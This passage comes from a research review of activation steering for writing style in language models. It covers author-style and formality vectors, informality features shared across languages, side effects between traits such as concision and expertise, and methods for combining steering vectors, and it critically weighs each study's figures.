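With six aspects this is −0.2. Pure noise in a space with thousands of dimensions would put almost every pair near −0.2, so nearly all of them would be negative. The 40% of pairs that were not negative are therefore more informative than the 60% that were, and suggest that the aspects fall into groups, with perspective and structure in one and syntax and vocabulary in the other.

The backbone has a similar problem, because every subtraction uses the same exemplar as its positive text. If the exemplar and six rewrites were seven unrelated points scattered evenly around a centre, any two differences from the exemplar would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, because both include the exemplar. The remainders would be about 65% of the vectors' length, close to the 63% that Tran and colleagues found.

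Real rewrites are related to their source, and unrelated points wouldn't produce the large gap between tone and structure. But the aspects with the largest remainders are also the ones whose rewrites changed the most besides the intended aspect, and these extra changes might be why the remainders are large.

The backbone might also have little to do with the author. The exemplars are human posts, and the model wrote all the rewrites, so every vector points partly from machine writing to human writing. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting model may help create the backbone, and they suggest repeating the analysis with another model.

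Their best reply to these doubts is an experiment in steering. They kept the shared direction u fixed and added the combined remainders r in varying amounts:

v = u + λr

At λ = 0 only the shared direction remains. A negative λ reverses the remainders, and a λ above 1 amplifies them.

| λ | Style match |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.153 |
| −0.5 | 0.192 |
| 0 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.310 |
| 1 | 0.339 |
| 1.5 | 0.359 |

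Reversing the remainders lowered the match and amplifying them raised it. This suggests they are not just noise, because reversing noise should make no difference. The comparison between λ = −1 and λ = 1 is the most convincing because both add a vector of the same length to u, so the difference can't come just from stronger steering. Some doubt remains because the method that combines the remainders weights every number in them separately, which can bring back some of the shared direction. A negative λ would then weaken u as well.

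The remainders do very little by themselves. At a strength of 0.5 they gave a style match of −0.166, about the same as the unsteered model, though Tran and colleagues take the negative score as a sign that the remainders need the backbone as an anchor. The shared direction alone reached 0.267 and the best combination of the full aspect vectors reached 0.378, so the shared direction provided about four-fifths of the best combination's improvement over no steering. That may be enough for a user who only wants a noticeable shift.

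### Merging the aspects into one vector

Plain averaging loses remainders that cancel, so Tran and colleagues use a method called PCB-Merging, which gives every number in every vector its own weight:

weight = (size of this number / total size of the same number across all aspects) + cosine similarity with the other aspects

The vectors (5, 4) and (5, −2) share a first number, but their second numbers, the remainders, have opposite signs and unequal sizes. Their average is (5, 1), so the second number is a fifth of the first. Merging them without the step that discards less important numbers gives about (9.9, 3.0), where the second number is 30% of the first. Merging therefore preserves more of the stronger remainder than averaging does. Exactly opposed remainders still cancel, however. The vectors (5, 3) and (5, −3) get equal weights and merge into (9.7, 0).

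The result is still one vector per layer. When the method does well, that is evidence for the first claim, that one vector can carry a complicated style if it is built from the right examples. It isn't clear how many aspects the vector needs. On the development set, figurative language alone gave a style match of 0.463, merging it with tone gave 0.483, and merging four aspects gave 0.485. Using all of the aspects lowered the match to 0.388.

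### The benchmarks and the formality control

The main tests were rewriting Reddit comments, tweets and longer posts in another author's style. Tran and colleagues compared their merged vector with a single vector from a neutral rewrite, much like StyleVector, and with TinyStyler, a small model trained for this task. They also ran a control on GYAFC's formal and informal sentences, because they expected several aspects to help less when the target is one broad attribute. These are style-match scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

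| Task | Single vector, Llama | Merged, Llama | Single vector, Qwen | Merged, Qwen | TinyStyler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.552 | 0.676 | 0.655 | 0.678 | 0.788 |
| Tweets | 0.567 | 0.763 | 0.737 | 0.756 | 0.811 |
| Longer posts | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.714 |
| Formal to informal | 0.457 | 0.772 | – | 0.707 | 0.872 |
| Informal to formal | 0.563 | 0.568 | – | 0.627 | 0.880 |

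On Qwen3-4B, the single vector came within about 0.02 of the merged one on all three authorship tasks. The large gains from separate aspects appear only on the smaller Llama model and only for the two kinds of short text. These results give little support to the claim that an author's style generally needs more than one contrast.

Prompting Qwen to describe the same aspects in words and then rewrite the Reddit comments to match did worse, scoring 0.478. Simply telling it to imitate the exemplar gave a higher score, but mainly because it copied phrases from the exemplar.

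TinyStyler has the best scores in most of the table, but its training used the same kind of style embedding that was used to compute them. When scored with LUAR, the other style embedding from the test of strengths, the merged vector on Qwen beat TinyStyler on all three authorship tasks. TinyStyler made Reddit comments 4.4 times as long on average and cut the longer posts to about a third of their length, which makes the automatic scores hard to compare.

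Tran and colleagues therefore had three people judge each of 70 Reddit rewrites. Of the 210 judgments, 114 favored the merged vector, 71 favored TinyStyler and 25 were ties, so the merged vector won 62% of the judgments that weren't ties. GPT-4.1 chose the merged vector in 71% of comparisons for Reddit, 81% for tweets and 94% for longer posts, where TinyStyler's shortened versions probably made the choice easy.

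These preferences are better evidence about the two systems than about whether a register is one direction or many. TinyStyler is a much smaller model than Qwen3-4B, and the human test used the shortest items to save reading time. In a fairer test of the aspects, the same raters would compare the merged vector with the single one.

In the formality control, the merged vector's advantage over TinyStyler disappeared. GPT-4.1 chose the merged vector's output in 50% of comparisons and TinyStyler's in 45%. Tran and colleagues conclude that using separate aspects helps most when a style has several dimensions, and that formality does not have several.

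On Llama, combining several aspects in a merged vector clearly improved the score only when the target was informal. The merged vector scored 0.772 on that task, against 0.457 for the single vector. This gain is larger than on any of the authorship tasks, although the merged vector also preserved less of the meaning (0.604 against 0.726). When the target was formal, the extra aspects barely helped, with scores of 0.568 for the merged vector and 0.563 for the single one. Perhaps there are more ways to be informal than formal. A casual writer may use slang, fragments, missing capitals or strings of exclamation marks, and one contrast with neutral text may capture only some of them.

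### Informality in three languages

If a model had a single representation of informality, it should work in any language the model knows. Kialy and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-9B-IT by looking for SAE features that were more active on slang than on literal uses of the same words. They took the top 100 features each for English, Hebrew and Russian and counted the overlaps:

| Features in the top 100 of | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
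|---|---|---|
| All three languages | 9 | 10 |
| Two languages | 32 | 30 |
| One language | 209 | 210 |

To find out how much overlap to expect by chance, they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times. On average, 0.74 features landed in all three lists, and the highest count was 7. Chance therefore doesn't explain the shared set, but the set is small. Most features that respond to slang respond strongly in only one language.

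The count of "only one" depends on the cut-off, since a feature ranked 101st in Russian counts as missing there. But some features are clearly specific to certain languages. One was 38 percentage points more active on Russian slang than on literal Russian, and 22 points more active on Hebrew slang than on literal Hebrew, but showed no difference in English.

No single feature identified slang well either. The best candidate at layer 20 was right 97% of the time when active, but it was active on only 24% of the slang. This is probably the best evidence against the second claim for a register, because different examples of slang activate different features. Still, Kialy and colleagues never removed the shared features to test whether the model depends on them.

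The choice of words may explain part of the overlap. The Hebrew list had only 18 slang terms and the Russian list 15, and five terms supplied 79% of the Hebrew slang and 58% of the Russian. All three lists include "fire" in the sense of "great", and the Hebrew and Russian lists both include "bomb". Some shared features may therefore respond to these metaphors or to enthusiastic praise. Kialy and colleagues found that the two strongest features favour "dudes" and "vibes", but also "coolest" and "awesome".

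The ten shared features at layer 20 point in loosely related directions. Their average cosine similarity to one another is 0.152, which is almost eight times the typical size of their similarity to random features but still small, equivalent to an angle of about 81 degrees. The steering vector is the average of all ten, and each feature has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.49 with it. One vector can therefore represent the group without being very close to any single feature.

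### Steering languages that supplied no examples

Kialy and colleagues then steered with this average in nine languages. They had not used six of these languages (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic) to choose the features, although Gemma's training data presumably included all six. The model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "I think that", in each language at six steering strengths from −150 to 100. GPT-4o-mini scored the formality of every completion from 0 to 1.

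Average formality in the six new languages fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal one. It fell in all six, with most of the change on the informal side. The correlation between steering strength and formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese, so many completions didn't follow the trend closely.

A control with random features shows that steering strongly in an arbitrary direction does not make text look casual. In English, five vectors built from random features left average formality between 0.42 and 0.44 at strengths of −150, 0 and 150, while the shared features lowered it from 0.615 to 0.165 over the same range. Results in German were similar.

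The scores are less reliable outside English and German. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.62 overall, but the correlation was much higher for English (0.77) and German (0.80) than for Hebrew (0.47) and Russian (0.37). Nobody checked the scores for Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian or Amharic, so the results for five of the six new languages rely on GPT-4o-mini's ratings alone.

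About 10% of the completions also switched language, mostly to English, and this happened more often when steering towards informality. A switch to English slang could lower the formality score even if the vector didn't control formality in Thai or Hindi. Switching probably doesn't explain the whole effect. If a fifth of the completions at the highest strength had switched, and each had scored 0 instead of 0.5, the average would fall by 0.1, a third of the observed drop. Scoring only the completions that stayed in the right language would show how much of the drop remains.

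Kialy and colleagues argue that the vector brings out each language's own slang instead of translating English expressions. They cite, among other examples, a Russian completion that calls a film a "bomb". But that word was the most common slang term in their Russian examples, so it isn't surprising that it reappears. Slang from the six new languages would be more persuasive, provided native speakers confirmed that people use it.

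Even features that don't respond to English slang often favour English words. The feature that responds to Hebrew and Russian slang but not English favours "stuff", "stupid", "crazy" and "gonna". In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy and colleagues suggest that the shared representation may be partly an English hub that other languages pass through. One vector could still work in many languages, but the idea of informality it represents would be less universal.

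### Comparing one register's vector with another's

Testing the third claim requires vectors for several registers, all computed in the same way from the same content. No such comparison seems to have been published for formal, technical and poetic English. Anyone who makes one will need to choose the method carefully, because two reasonable methods can give opposite answers.

Suppose that the average activations for four registers (formal, casual, technical and poetic) and for neutral text are all equally far apart. If a researcher subtracts the neutral average from each of the four, every pair of resulting vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the registers seem to share an axis. If the researcher instead subtracts the average of the other three registers from each one, as Konen and colleagues would, the same activations give every pair a similarity of −0.33, and the registers seem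 to conflict.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares vectors for instructions such as answering in a particular language. Difference-of-means vectors for two languages typically had a similarity above 0.45, while most vectors taken from SAE features had a similarity close to 0. The paper interprets the higher similarity as a sign of structure shared by the languages, but a common baseline could produce much of it.

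Two methods of computing a vector can give similar directions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a difference of means and a logistic regression gave almost the same direction for compassion in two models and for honesty in Llama, with average similarities of 0.94 to 0.99. For honesty in Qwen, the average was 0.80. Both methods used the same activations, whereas Braun's vectors for a single trait were computed from different kinds of prompt and sometimes had almost no similarity.

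Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, steered Qwen3-4B to write abstracts in the style of particular computer scientists. They made one vector by subtracting activations for the model's own neutral abstracts from activations for the author's. The other came from a network trained to predict a useful vector from three of the author's abstracts. The two vectors worked about equally well, even though they were almost at right angles at the layers compared (cosine similarity −0.03 to −0.05).

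The two vectors work equally well, but both effects are small. A classifier attributed 31.0% of the unsteered abstracts to the right author, compared with 34.5% and 35.0% of the steered ones. That is seven and eight more abstracts out of 203. Popp and colleagues also acknowledge that both vectors may make the text more human without capturing the individual author. Their result is a good reason not to use cosine similarity to measure whether a vector works, but it is weaker evidence that a style has two unrelated directions.

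Du and colleagues' paper again comes closest to comparing registers. They had two sets of texts, one with the four tones and one written for four audiences: specialists, the general public, children and peers. The difference between specialist and child-friendly language is close to a difference in technical register.

Among the tones, one direction accounted for 76% to 82% of the variation between the averages, and two directions accounted for 92% to 95%. This is consistent with one main axis, perhaps running from formal and restrained writing to casual and enthusiastic writing, plus some variation outside it. Among the audiences, one direction accounted for only about 67%.

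When Du and colleagues erased the tone directions, the tone measures fell by about half, while the audience measures fell by no more than about 3% in any of the three models. This suggests that a model can represent "formal" separately from "for specialists". The main reservation is that these directions describe how tone and audience change the difference between good and bad news, so they may not match the directions for the registers themselves.

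### Biber's dimensions as a rival picture

Biber needed six dimensions to describe the registers of English, so linguists would not expect register to lie on a single axis. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses his dimensions to compare model and human writing.

On this view, formal and casual English differ mainly on Biber's Dimension 1, which would explain why one vector can change so much of a text. Fiction stands out on Dimension 2, so making a report more or less formal would not turn it into a story. Poetic English may need something else, since Biber's features are mostly grammatical and don't include metre or rhyme.

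A model has enough information to tell many kinds of text apart. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise genres from the activations of Mistral-7B. On a combined measure of precision and coverage, the classifiers scored up to 98% on one dataset and 71% on another. But genres also differ in topic, and a classifier can succeed whether genres are separated along one direction or many.

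Biber's dimensions describe finished texts, so they may not match directions inside a model. One vector could change several dimensions at once, or two vectors could change the same one. The dimensions are still an easy way to test what a register vector does. A researcher could steer with formal, technical and poetic vectors, score the outputs on all six dimensions, and compare them with human texts in each register. If the formal vector changed only contractions and pronouns, while human formal writing also differed on the other dimensions, the vector would be shifting only part of the register.

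## Unintended changes in other traits, and combining directions

Changing one trait of a model's writing often changes others. The most detailed measurements of these side effects come from prompting, so they are better evidence about which traits change together than about what a vector does. The overlap also matters when combining vectors for two traits, such as formality and brevity, because one vector can strengthen the other or cancel part of it.

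### What one style word does to the rest

*A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and identified 12 style words common in those papers' prompts: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious, polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient. The list doesn't include "formal" or "casual", though "expert", "polite" and "friendly" come close to describing register.

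The study used 200 opening messages, half of them task requests and half everyday conversation. GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B answered them with an instruction such as "Please be concise in your response." Each message got five answers for each of 12 style words and one neutral answer, or 61 answers in all. The reported total of 12,200 equals 200 × 61, so it probably counts one model rather than all three. Qwen3-8B then compared styled answers with neutral ones and had to choose which showed more of a given trait. A win rate of 50% means no change in that trait.

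| Instruction | Trait judged | Win rate against neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | Expert | 25.6% |
| Concise | Helpful | 23.2% |
| Efficient | Expert | 34.6% |
| Expert | Efficient | 66.0% |
| Impartial | Empathetic | 40.1% |
| Empathetic | Impartial | 57.6% |

Asking for concise answers made them seem much less expert. Some effects also reverse depending on which trait is requested. For example, asking for expert answers made them seem more efficient, but asking for efficient answers made them seem less expert. Side effects were generally stronger in everyday conversation than in task requests, where GPT-5-mini showed only weak ones.

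### Repairing the damage with a vector

All of these side effects come from prompting. Cho and colleagues used steering only as a repair, adding a vector for the trait that the prompt had suppressed. These are Llama's win rates for concise and expert on the test messages:

| Method | Concise | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for concise | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Prompt for expert | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Prompt naming both | 0.48 | 0.71 |
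| Prompt for concise, plus expert vector | 0.37 | 0.66 |

The vector restored expertise, but the answers became less concise than neutral ones. The prompt naming both traits kept more of the brevity, but its scores were almost identical to those of the prompt for "expert" alone, so the word "concise" may have had no effect.

This was a rather unfavourable test of steering. The published procedure uses the layer that best expresses the missing trait, without checking the trait already in the prompt, and adds the vector at full strength, with no α to tune. A lower strength might have kept the answers shorter. The vector also comes from multiple-choice questions in which the styled answer is always choice A, so it probably includes some of the difference between answering "A" and answering "B".

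Using a vector to repair one trait didn't always weaken the trait the prompt asked for. When the prompt asked Llama to be curious, an empathy vector raised the win rate for empathy from 0.44 to 0.82 and for curiosity from 0.82 to 0.94.

### Length, the judge and the language

Length probably explains a lot of the lost expertise. Concise answers were longer than neutral ones in less than 21% of comparisons, while expert answers were typically longer in more than 70%. A short answer has less room for technical terms, reasons and qualifications. The judge may also associate length with expertise. Comparing answers of equal length would help separate these explanations, but Cho and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

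Length can't explain everything, because the longer expert answers also won on efficiency. The judge's own associations are a likely cause of that result. Answers to the instruction "be helpful" won on both efficiency (59.0%) and detail (62.9%), which suggests that Qwen3-8B rates good answers higher on whatever quality it is asked about. It could not call a tie, so even a faint association could decide a comparison. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that no real users assessed the conversations.

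Some traits also go together in English, as Biber's dimensions show, so a model that changes them together is imitating English correctly. Changing them together is a fault only if the model can't separate traits that people can. People can be both concise and expert, as in the technical version of the bridge notice, which is shorter than the formal version and sounds more expert.

To find the source of the problem, specialists could write short and long answers to the same questions for the same judge to compare. If the judge also rated the specialists' short answers as less expert, the model that wrote the original answers would not be the main cause.

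### Overlap inside the model

The judge can't cause overlap between the vectors themselves. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for five tones in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 14, the cosine similarity was −0.45 between concise and expert, and 0.46 between casual and empathetic.

The positive figure is more surprising, because five unrelated tones would have an average similarity of −0.25 if each tone's examples were contrasted with examples of the other four. Length may account for part of the opposition between concise and expert beyond that baseline.

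Steering one trait can also directly change another. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2-7B-Chat away from sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). On two-choice questions, sycophantic choices fell from 85.0% to 46.0%, but warm choices also fell, from 61.5% to 26.5%. Steering towards warmth hardly changed sycophancy. The researchers suspect that some of their examples showed both traits, so better examples might reduce the overlap. By comparison, changing the reading level of Braun and colleagues' summaries had little effect on sentiment or topic.

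Steering register will probably also change how much a model hedges. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied wording that linguists associate with women's English, such as hedges, tag questions like "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". GPT-4 rewrote 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, once with these features and once without them. The more direct versions, without these features, got more formal replies in all three categories. Telling the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name made almost no difference.

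They then trained a classifier on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 5 it distinguished the two versions with 98.8% accuracy, and they used the direction it had learned for steering. Steering towards the women-associated wording produced more hedging and other signs of uncertainty. A formality vector could easily affect hedging too if its casual examples contain more of it than its formal ones.

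The steered text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of strengths. Van Koevering and Field take this as evidence that the wording is entangled with features the model needs for coherent writing. That is possible, but narrow ranges are common in steering, and they steered at layer 5 of 28, which is earlier than most researchers do. The rewrites also changed several features at once, so the experiment can't show whether the model links hedges with words like "lovely" or whether the direction combines them only because the rewrites did.

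### Four ways to combine vectors

*Plain sum.* The simplest way to steer for two traits is to add both vectors:

h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

When steering vectors are added together, a longer one can dominate the sum, and any part they share is added twice. Suppose v₁ = (3, 0) makes text more formal and v₂ = (2, 2) makes it more technical, where the first number measures formality. With both strengths at 1, the sum is (5, 2), so the text becomes more formal than the user intended.

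*Orthogonalising.* This removes the part of the second vector that lies along the first, much as Du and colleagues did to protect sentiment:

v₂' = v₂ − (v₂ · v̂₁)v̂₁

Here v̂₁ is v₁ scaled to length 1. In the example, v₂' is (2, 2) − 2(1, 0) = (0, 2), and the new sum is (3, 2). The method also helps when the vectors conflict. If v₂ were (−2, 2), the plain sum would be (1, 2), with most of the formality lost. Orthogonalising would again give (3, 2).

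However, the result depends on which vector the user orthogonalises. If the user orthogonalises v₁ against v₂ in the first example, instead of v₂ against v₁, v₁ becomes (1.5, −1.5) and the sum is (3.5, 0.5), with little of the second number left. Orthogonalising can also remove something useful. If formality is part of technical writing, (0, 2) is no longer a complete technical vector.

Ogasawara and colleagues avoid the problem of order by calculating how much of each vector an activation contains and setting both amounts to chosen values at once. They tested this by trying to reduce sycophancy and increase warmth together. Ordinary addition gave 30.0% warm choices and the new method gave 43.0%, with sycophancy at 51.5% in both cases. Both methods left the model less warm than it was without steering, when it made 61.5% warm choices.

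A version that added fixed amounts in the new coordinates reached 42.0%. This is puzzling, because adding a fixed amount of v₁ in those coordinates and converting back is mathematically the same as adding v₁ in the ordinary way. The two methods may have used different steering strengths.

The vectors can also be added at separate layers, each at the layer where it works best and with its own α. This avoids summing them at a single layer, but the model has already processed the first vector's change when the second is added, so the disturbances from the two can accumulate.

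*Averaging unit vectors.* Every vector is scaled to length 1, and their average goes in at one layer:

h' = h + (α/n) Σ v̂ⱼ

This prevents a long vector from dominating and leaves only one strength to tune, whatever the number of traits n.

### Two traits, then four

Subbiah and colleagues compared several of these methods on their writing traits. The table gives the average score when steering for two traits together, the points lost compared with steering for each trait alone, and coherence. All use 100-point scales.

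| Method | Qwen: trait score | Loss | Coherence | Llama: trait score | Loss | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | 28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average at tuned strengths | 45.4 | 29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit average, layer 16 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit average, layer 20 | 56.4 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

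Every method lost between 16 and 40 points. Only unit averaging kept the text coherent on both models, but the traits were generally weaker. At layer 20 of Qwen, however, it had the highest trait score and acceptable coherence, although one trait was clearly stronger than the other (63.0 against 49.7).

The first three rows of the table are not fully independent. When two traits had different best layers, Subbiah and colleagues couldn't orthogonalise or average the two directions at one layer, so they used separate layers in all three conditions. The table therefore understates any real difference between these methods. The study also didn't test the most obvious method, a plain sum at a single layer.

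Part of the loss from unit averaging is simple arithmetic. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of c, their average pushes the activation along each trait's direction by

α(1 + c)/2

Steering for one trait alone would push it by α. In the unit average, two vectors at right angles each get half that push. With Ghasemi and colleagues' similarities, casual and empathetic would each get 73%, but concise and expert would each get only 27.5%. Four vectors at right angles each get a quarter, and the total push is half as large as with one vector. This weaker push probably explains why coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues added traits to the average. They suggest that α needs to grow with the number of traits, but they kept it fixed.

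Most methods produced little or no trace of the traits when four were combined. Interference is only one of the reasons for this failure. The test used summaries and emails, where many vectors were already weaker, and some combinations were demanding. One combined a formal tone, intense emotion, alliteration and second-person narration in an email. Another included third-person perspective, which had been hard to steer even by itself.

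### Why did pessimistic poetry work?

The output of Xu and Sheng's edited model, by contrast, was nearly always both pessimistic and poetic. The most important difference may be that they added their two vectors instead of averaging them, so neither trait lost half its strength. They also edited every block of the model, while Subbiah and colleagues steered at one or two layers.

The choice of traits probably helped as well. Gloomy poetry is common, and a model trained on a lot of it may combine the two traits easily. The aspects of an author's style that Tran and colleagues merged had a similar advantage, because they all came from the same person's writing. But Xu and Sheng had almost as much success with poetry and emoji, a much less common pairing, so compatibility can't be the whole explanation.

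The scoring also differed, since a moderately gloomy poem could pass GPT-4's yes-or-no check while scoring 50 out of 100 on each trait. Testing both methods on the same pairs of traits with the same judge would show how much of the gap comes from the methods themselves.

### K-Steering: a direction that depends on the activation

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, replace the stored vectors with a small neural network. Their method, K-Steering, works as follows:

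1. Train the network to recognise which of several tones an activation belongs to. It gives each tone k a score g_k(h).
2. While the model writes, compute a loss that is low when the wanted tones score highly and the unwanted ones don't:

   L = −(average score of wanted tones) + (average score of unwanted tones)

3. Move the activation in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

   h' = h − α∇L

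The network's curved boundaries are essential because they let the best direction change from one activation to the next. If each score were a weighted sum, w_k · h, the step for two wanted tones would always be α(w₁ + w₂)/2, which is another average of two fixed vectors.

Oozeer and colleagues tested the method on ToneBank, their collection of 1,184 questions that people could sensibly answer in any of six tones, including expert, casual and concise. A second classifier, reading the model's last layer, measured how much the average probability of the target tones rose:

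| Tones at once | Method | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difference of means | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 2 | Averaged vectors | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 3 | Averaged vectors | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

K-Steering did better in eight of the nine comparisons and worse in the other, with two tones on Mistral. Oozeer and colleagues nevertheless write that it did better for every model and number of tones.

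The measure exaggerates the drop from one tone to three, because the six probabilities must add up to 1 and three target tones can therefore average at most 0.33. They average 0.17 before steering, when all combinations count equally, so they can rise by only 0.17. The measure also favours K-Steering, because the second classifier has the same design as the one K-Steering optimises for. When GPT-4o-mini judged the text itself in cases where the two methods differed most, it chose the averaged vectors for three tones on both Llama and Mistral.

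Ghasemi and colleagues later retested K-Steering on ToneBank and found much less benefit. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores from 0 to 10 for the target tones on Llama-3.2-3B:

| Tones at once | Unsteered | Vector addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |

With two or three tones, K-Steering scored below the unsteered model. ORBIT, introduced in the paper that reports these scores, rotates the part of the activation that lies in the space of the chosen traits, without changing its length. It acts only where the activation points away from at least one of those traits. ORBIT scored best in this comparison, but its gain also shrank, from 2.31 points for one tone to 0.57 for three.

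This comparison may not have tested K-Steering fairly. On Qwen2.5-7B, its scores for one, two and three tones were within 0.03 of the unsteered model's, which suggests that the strength selected in tuning was too small to matter. Still, two groups have now tested K-Steering on the same collection of tones and got very different results, so its advantage over adding vectors is far from certain.

### MAT-Steer: deciding which tokens need which vector

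In Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, each trait has a fixed vector and a gate that sets its strength at every token:

h' = h + Σ Gₜ(h)vₜ

The gate Gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that a small trained function computes from the activation. In the formal bridge notice, a gate for casual style might be 0.9 at "We regret to inform" and 0.1 at "ice", since "ice" is the same word in any register. Two vectors interfere less if they rarely act on the same token.

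Training moves the activations of undesirable examples towards those of desirable ones. It also penalises opening a gate where the text is already fine, opening gates more than necessary on undesirable examples, and using vectors that point in similar directions. After steering, the method rescales each activation to its original length.

On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a test of truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% on toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% on bias. Nguyen and colleagues then removed one component at a time and measured truthfulness. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points without the penalty for similar directions and by 4.6 points without the penalty for steering text that was already fine. Choosing where to steer therefore seems to matter more than keeping the vectors at right angles.

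The MAT-Steer experiments didn't include formal, casual or poetic writing. The closest one used five qualities of an answer: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4o gave MAT-Steer's answers a higher average score than those of the best competing steering method 55.8% of the time. But greater verbosity and complexity counted as improvements, so an answer could win partly by being longer. MAT-Steer would need a different test before anyone could recommend it for a register like concise technical prose.

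Ogasawara and colleagues tried to repeat the accuracy tests but couldn't fully reproduce the data split or adapt the code. Their unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already scored 89.0% on toxicity, so their absolute figures aren't comparable with the original ones. Their method, which sets activations to chosen positions, raised the three scores by 6 to 15.5 points with orthogonalising and by 7 to 21 points without it. Orthogonalising is therefore worth testing against the simpler version before adopting it.
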